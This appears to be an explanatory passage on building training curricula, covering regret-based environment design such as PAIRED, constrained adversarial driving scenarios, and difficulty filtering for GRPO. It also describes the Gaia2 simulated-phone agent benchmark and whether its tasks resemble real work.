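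The generator is rewarded when the antagonist succeeds in a scenario and the protagonist fails. If a scenario is impossible, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. Once the protagonist also succeeds, the generator has to build a harder scenario to be rewarded again. This produces a curriculum without anyone setting the difficulty.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising worst-case regret leads to a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every outcome is a clear success or a clear failure. Returns within each group must differ by less than the gap between the groups, as they do when successes are worth 0.8 to 1 and failures 0 to 0.2. Driving fits less well, since a late arrival, a scraped kerb and a near miss fall somewhere in between.

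### Estimating regret

PAIRED depends on having a skilled antagonist. If neither agent can yet handle the 15-metre gap, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for the impossible scene. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, note that regret gives little guidance early in training, when both agents are similarly unskilled. Their method uses two students and two generators. Each generator earns a reward when its own student does better than the other, so each student gets some tasks that suit it and some that are difficult for it. If one student forgets how to do a task, the difference in performance grows and the task tends to come back.

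Other methods estimate regret from the policy's own record instead of using a second agent. One method, MaxMC, takes the highest return so far in a scene and subtracts the return the policy currently expects. If the best return was 0.9 and the policy expects 0.4, the estimate is 0.5. MaxMC can't distinguish a scene the policy has never solved from an impossible one. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, which avoids estimating the best return but has the same limitation.

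*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines a generator, which can create new scenes but adapts slowly, with replay, which adapts quickly but can only reuse existing scenes.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging scenes, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their replacement did better, especially when the generator also got more frequent feedback while building a scene.

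A good estimate of regret may still lead to a narrow curriculum. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that regret does not measure whether a scene is new to the agent. A generator could keep producing slightly different cut-ins and never create a flooded road. In addition to high regret, their method favours scenes that lead the agent to situations and actions it has rarely experienced. The generator can still vary only the settings its designers provide.

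### Adversarial drivers and plausible behaviour

Adversarial generation for driving usually starts with an ordinary scene and changes what another road user does. A program might adjust when a car cuts in, how sharply it brakes or when a pedestrian steps out, run the scene again, and keep the changes that bring the policy's car closer to a crash. In training, the policy then trains on the scenes in which it failed. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers that work on a similar principle, for use in accelerated testing.

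Without constraints, the program would produce the 5-metre cut-in or a car that jumps sideways into the trained car's path. Designers can apply three kinds of constraint.

The first limit is physical. Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator, for instance, limits every car's acceleration and braking to 8 m/s² and prevents it from sliding sideways. An adversarial driver that obeys the same limits cannot appear in front of the trained car without warning. Changes to the starting scene need limits too. Koprulu and colleagues write that a program that moves, adds or removes road users would have to keep the scene drivable and consistent with the road layout.

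The second constraint concerns human behaviour. A manoeuvre can be physically possible even though almost no driver would attempt it. One solution is to estimate the probability P that a human driver would make the manoeuvre and give the adversary

score = chance of a crash + λ × ln P

Since ln P is negative, unlikely manoeuvres lower the score. Suppose a cut-in at 15 metres has a probability of one in 10,000 and makes the policy crash 60% of the time, while a cut-in at 12 metres has a probability of one in a million and makes it crash 90% of the time. The preferred manoeuvre depends on λ:

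| λ | Score at 15 metres | Score at 12 metres | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.32 | −0.48 | 15 metres |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 12 metres |

Someone has to choose λ, and in doing so decides how unusual a driver the car should prepare for. The probabilities are also least reliable for rare manoeuvres, because recordings contain few of them.

The third constraint, that a competent driver could avoid the crash, depends on which driver the designer uses as the reference. The careful driver in Regulation 157 needs 21 metres to avoid the crash in the cut-in example, so a designer using that driver would discard the 15-metre scene as unavoidable. A computer that reacted within 0.55 seconds could avoid the crash at 15 metres by braking. Using the human reference would therefore remove scenes from which the policy could learn to drive more safely than a person.

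Recorded traffic does not always meet the third constraint either, as Cornelisse and colleagues found with abrupt cut-ins. They suggest ending training with a stage of difficult human driving in which the other road users do not respond, but they have not yet tested this.

Adversarial and regret-based generation differ little once the third constraint applies, since both then target scenes that the policy fails but a better driver would survive. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a teacher program that changes the settings of a driving scene as the policy improves, aiming for the simplest scenes the policy cannot yet solve. Koprulu and colleagues report that this approach speeds up learning in CARLA. They also note that earlier work on curricula and adversarial scenes for driving trained one car at a time and on a smaller scale than their own experiments.

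### Choosing tasks for language models

Language-model developers have to make the same kind of choice, but their scenarios are tasks, such as a mathematics problem, a bug to fix or a request to rearrange a calendar. Difficulty matters even more directly here, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt in the group gets the same reward.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure is

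1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate on the task | Groups that provide a learning signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, 92% of its eight-attempt groups will contain no success and be wasted. Larger groups help only if the model sometimes succeeds. With 64 attempts per group, 47% of the groups would contain at least one success, but each group would take eight times as much computing.

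Developers can estimate p by having the model attempt each task several times before training, and leave out tasks where p is close to 0 or 1. They have to repeat this as the model improves, because useful tasks become too easy. Like a driving curriculum, this filter selects tasks by difficulty rather than by how common they are, so it may leave out the most frequent request in an office because the model already handles it every time.

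A success rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the task may be too hard for now or it may be broken. A broken task might have instructions that leave out a necessary fact, or a verifier that rejects the right answer. A more capable model or a person can help distinguish these cases, much as the antagonist does in PAIRED.

### Gaia2, a simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated environment built at Meta for language-model agents. The environment imitates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, messages, a calendar, shopping and taxis, and gives the agent 101 tools for using them. Gaia2 is a benchmark, but its verifier is also designed to provide rewards for training.

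The environment and the tasks come from different sources. Programs generate ten "universes", each containing the complete phone data of one fictional person. The programs start from a synthetic description of that person and keep the apps consistent, so a friend in the contacts list also appears in the messages. Each universe contains 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, not counting file contents.

People then write the tasks:

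1. An annotator explores a universe and thinks of a request that tests mainly one ability, such as searching, handling ambiguity or meeting a deadline.
2. The annotator records the actions that a correct solution must take, the order in which they depend on one another, and any events that happen along the way, such as a friend replying with a different time.
3. Other annotators check the task, and a program checks its structure.
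4. A baseline agent attempts the task so that the team can adjust the difficulty.

This process produced 800 tasks. The team made another 320 by changing the conditions of existing tasks, for instance by adding spam and random tool failures or making the agent work through other agents. These changes resemble domain randomisation in a driving simulator.

The verifier checks every action that changes something, such as sending a message, against the annotator's list. The agent can take any number of read-only actions. Details such as an ID must match exactly, while a language model judges flexible text such as the wording of an email. On 450 hand-labeled attempts, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. With a language model alone as the judge, the figures were 53% and 83%.

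Time passes in the simulation while the agent is thinking. In one task, the agent must message some colleagues and order a taxi if nobody has replied after three minutes. GPT-5 (2025), at its highest reasoning setting, solved none of the time-sensitive tasks in three attempts at each. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model was thinking, it solved 34.4% of them.

GRPO would have had no learning signal on these tasks with the clock running, even though the model could work out what to do in about a third of attempts. Stopping the clock would provide a signal, but training would not reward faster answers. A developer could start with a slow clock and gradually speed it up, just as some designers of driving rewards would start with a small crash penalty and gradually increase it.

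### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Froger and colleagues based several of Gaia2's task categories on products that people use. The time-sensitive tasks, for example, reflect assistants that handle reminders and scheduled jobs. People can also solve every task. But the researchers did not compare the mix of tasks with a record of real requests, so it may not match what users ask for.

The need for automatic checking also affects what the tasks look like. In one task, the user asks which city most of their friends live in and tells the agent to return the first city alphabetically if there is a tie. Few people would add that instruction, but without it the task might have two correct answers. In another, the user asks the agent to make every contact aged 24 or younger one year older, which is easy to check but an unusual request.

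Real work often requires several abilities at once. Froger and colleagues tried writing tasks that deliberately combined three or more, but found them unnatural and hard to interpret as a test. They relied instead on tasks that combine abilities naturally, such as having to search for a contact before sending a timed message.

Taking tasks from real work solves part of the problem. SWE-bench, the source of the software repairs in the verifier studies, uses problems that developers reported in open-source Python projects. It includes only problems whose fixes came with changes to the tests, because checking the answers requires tests. It therefore leaves out work such as deciding which feature to build or explaining a design to a colleague.

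A developer could identify missing types of work by comparing how often each type of task appears in training and in a sample of real requests. To measure whether the training helped, the developer could train a model on the simulated tasks and have people compare its results on real work with those of a copy without that training. Froger and colleagues evaluated existing models and did not train any on Gaia2, so their results don't show whether training on it would improve real work.
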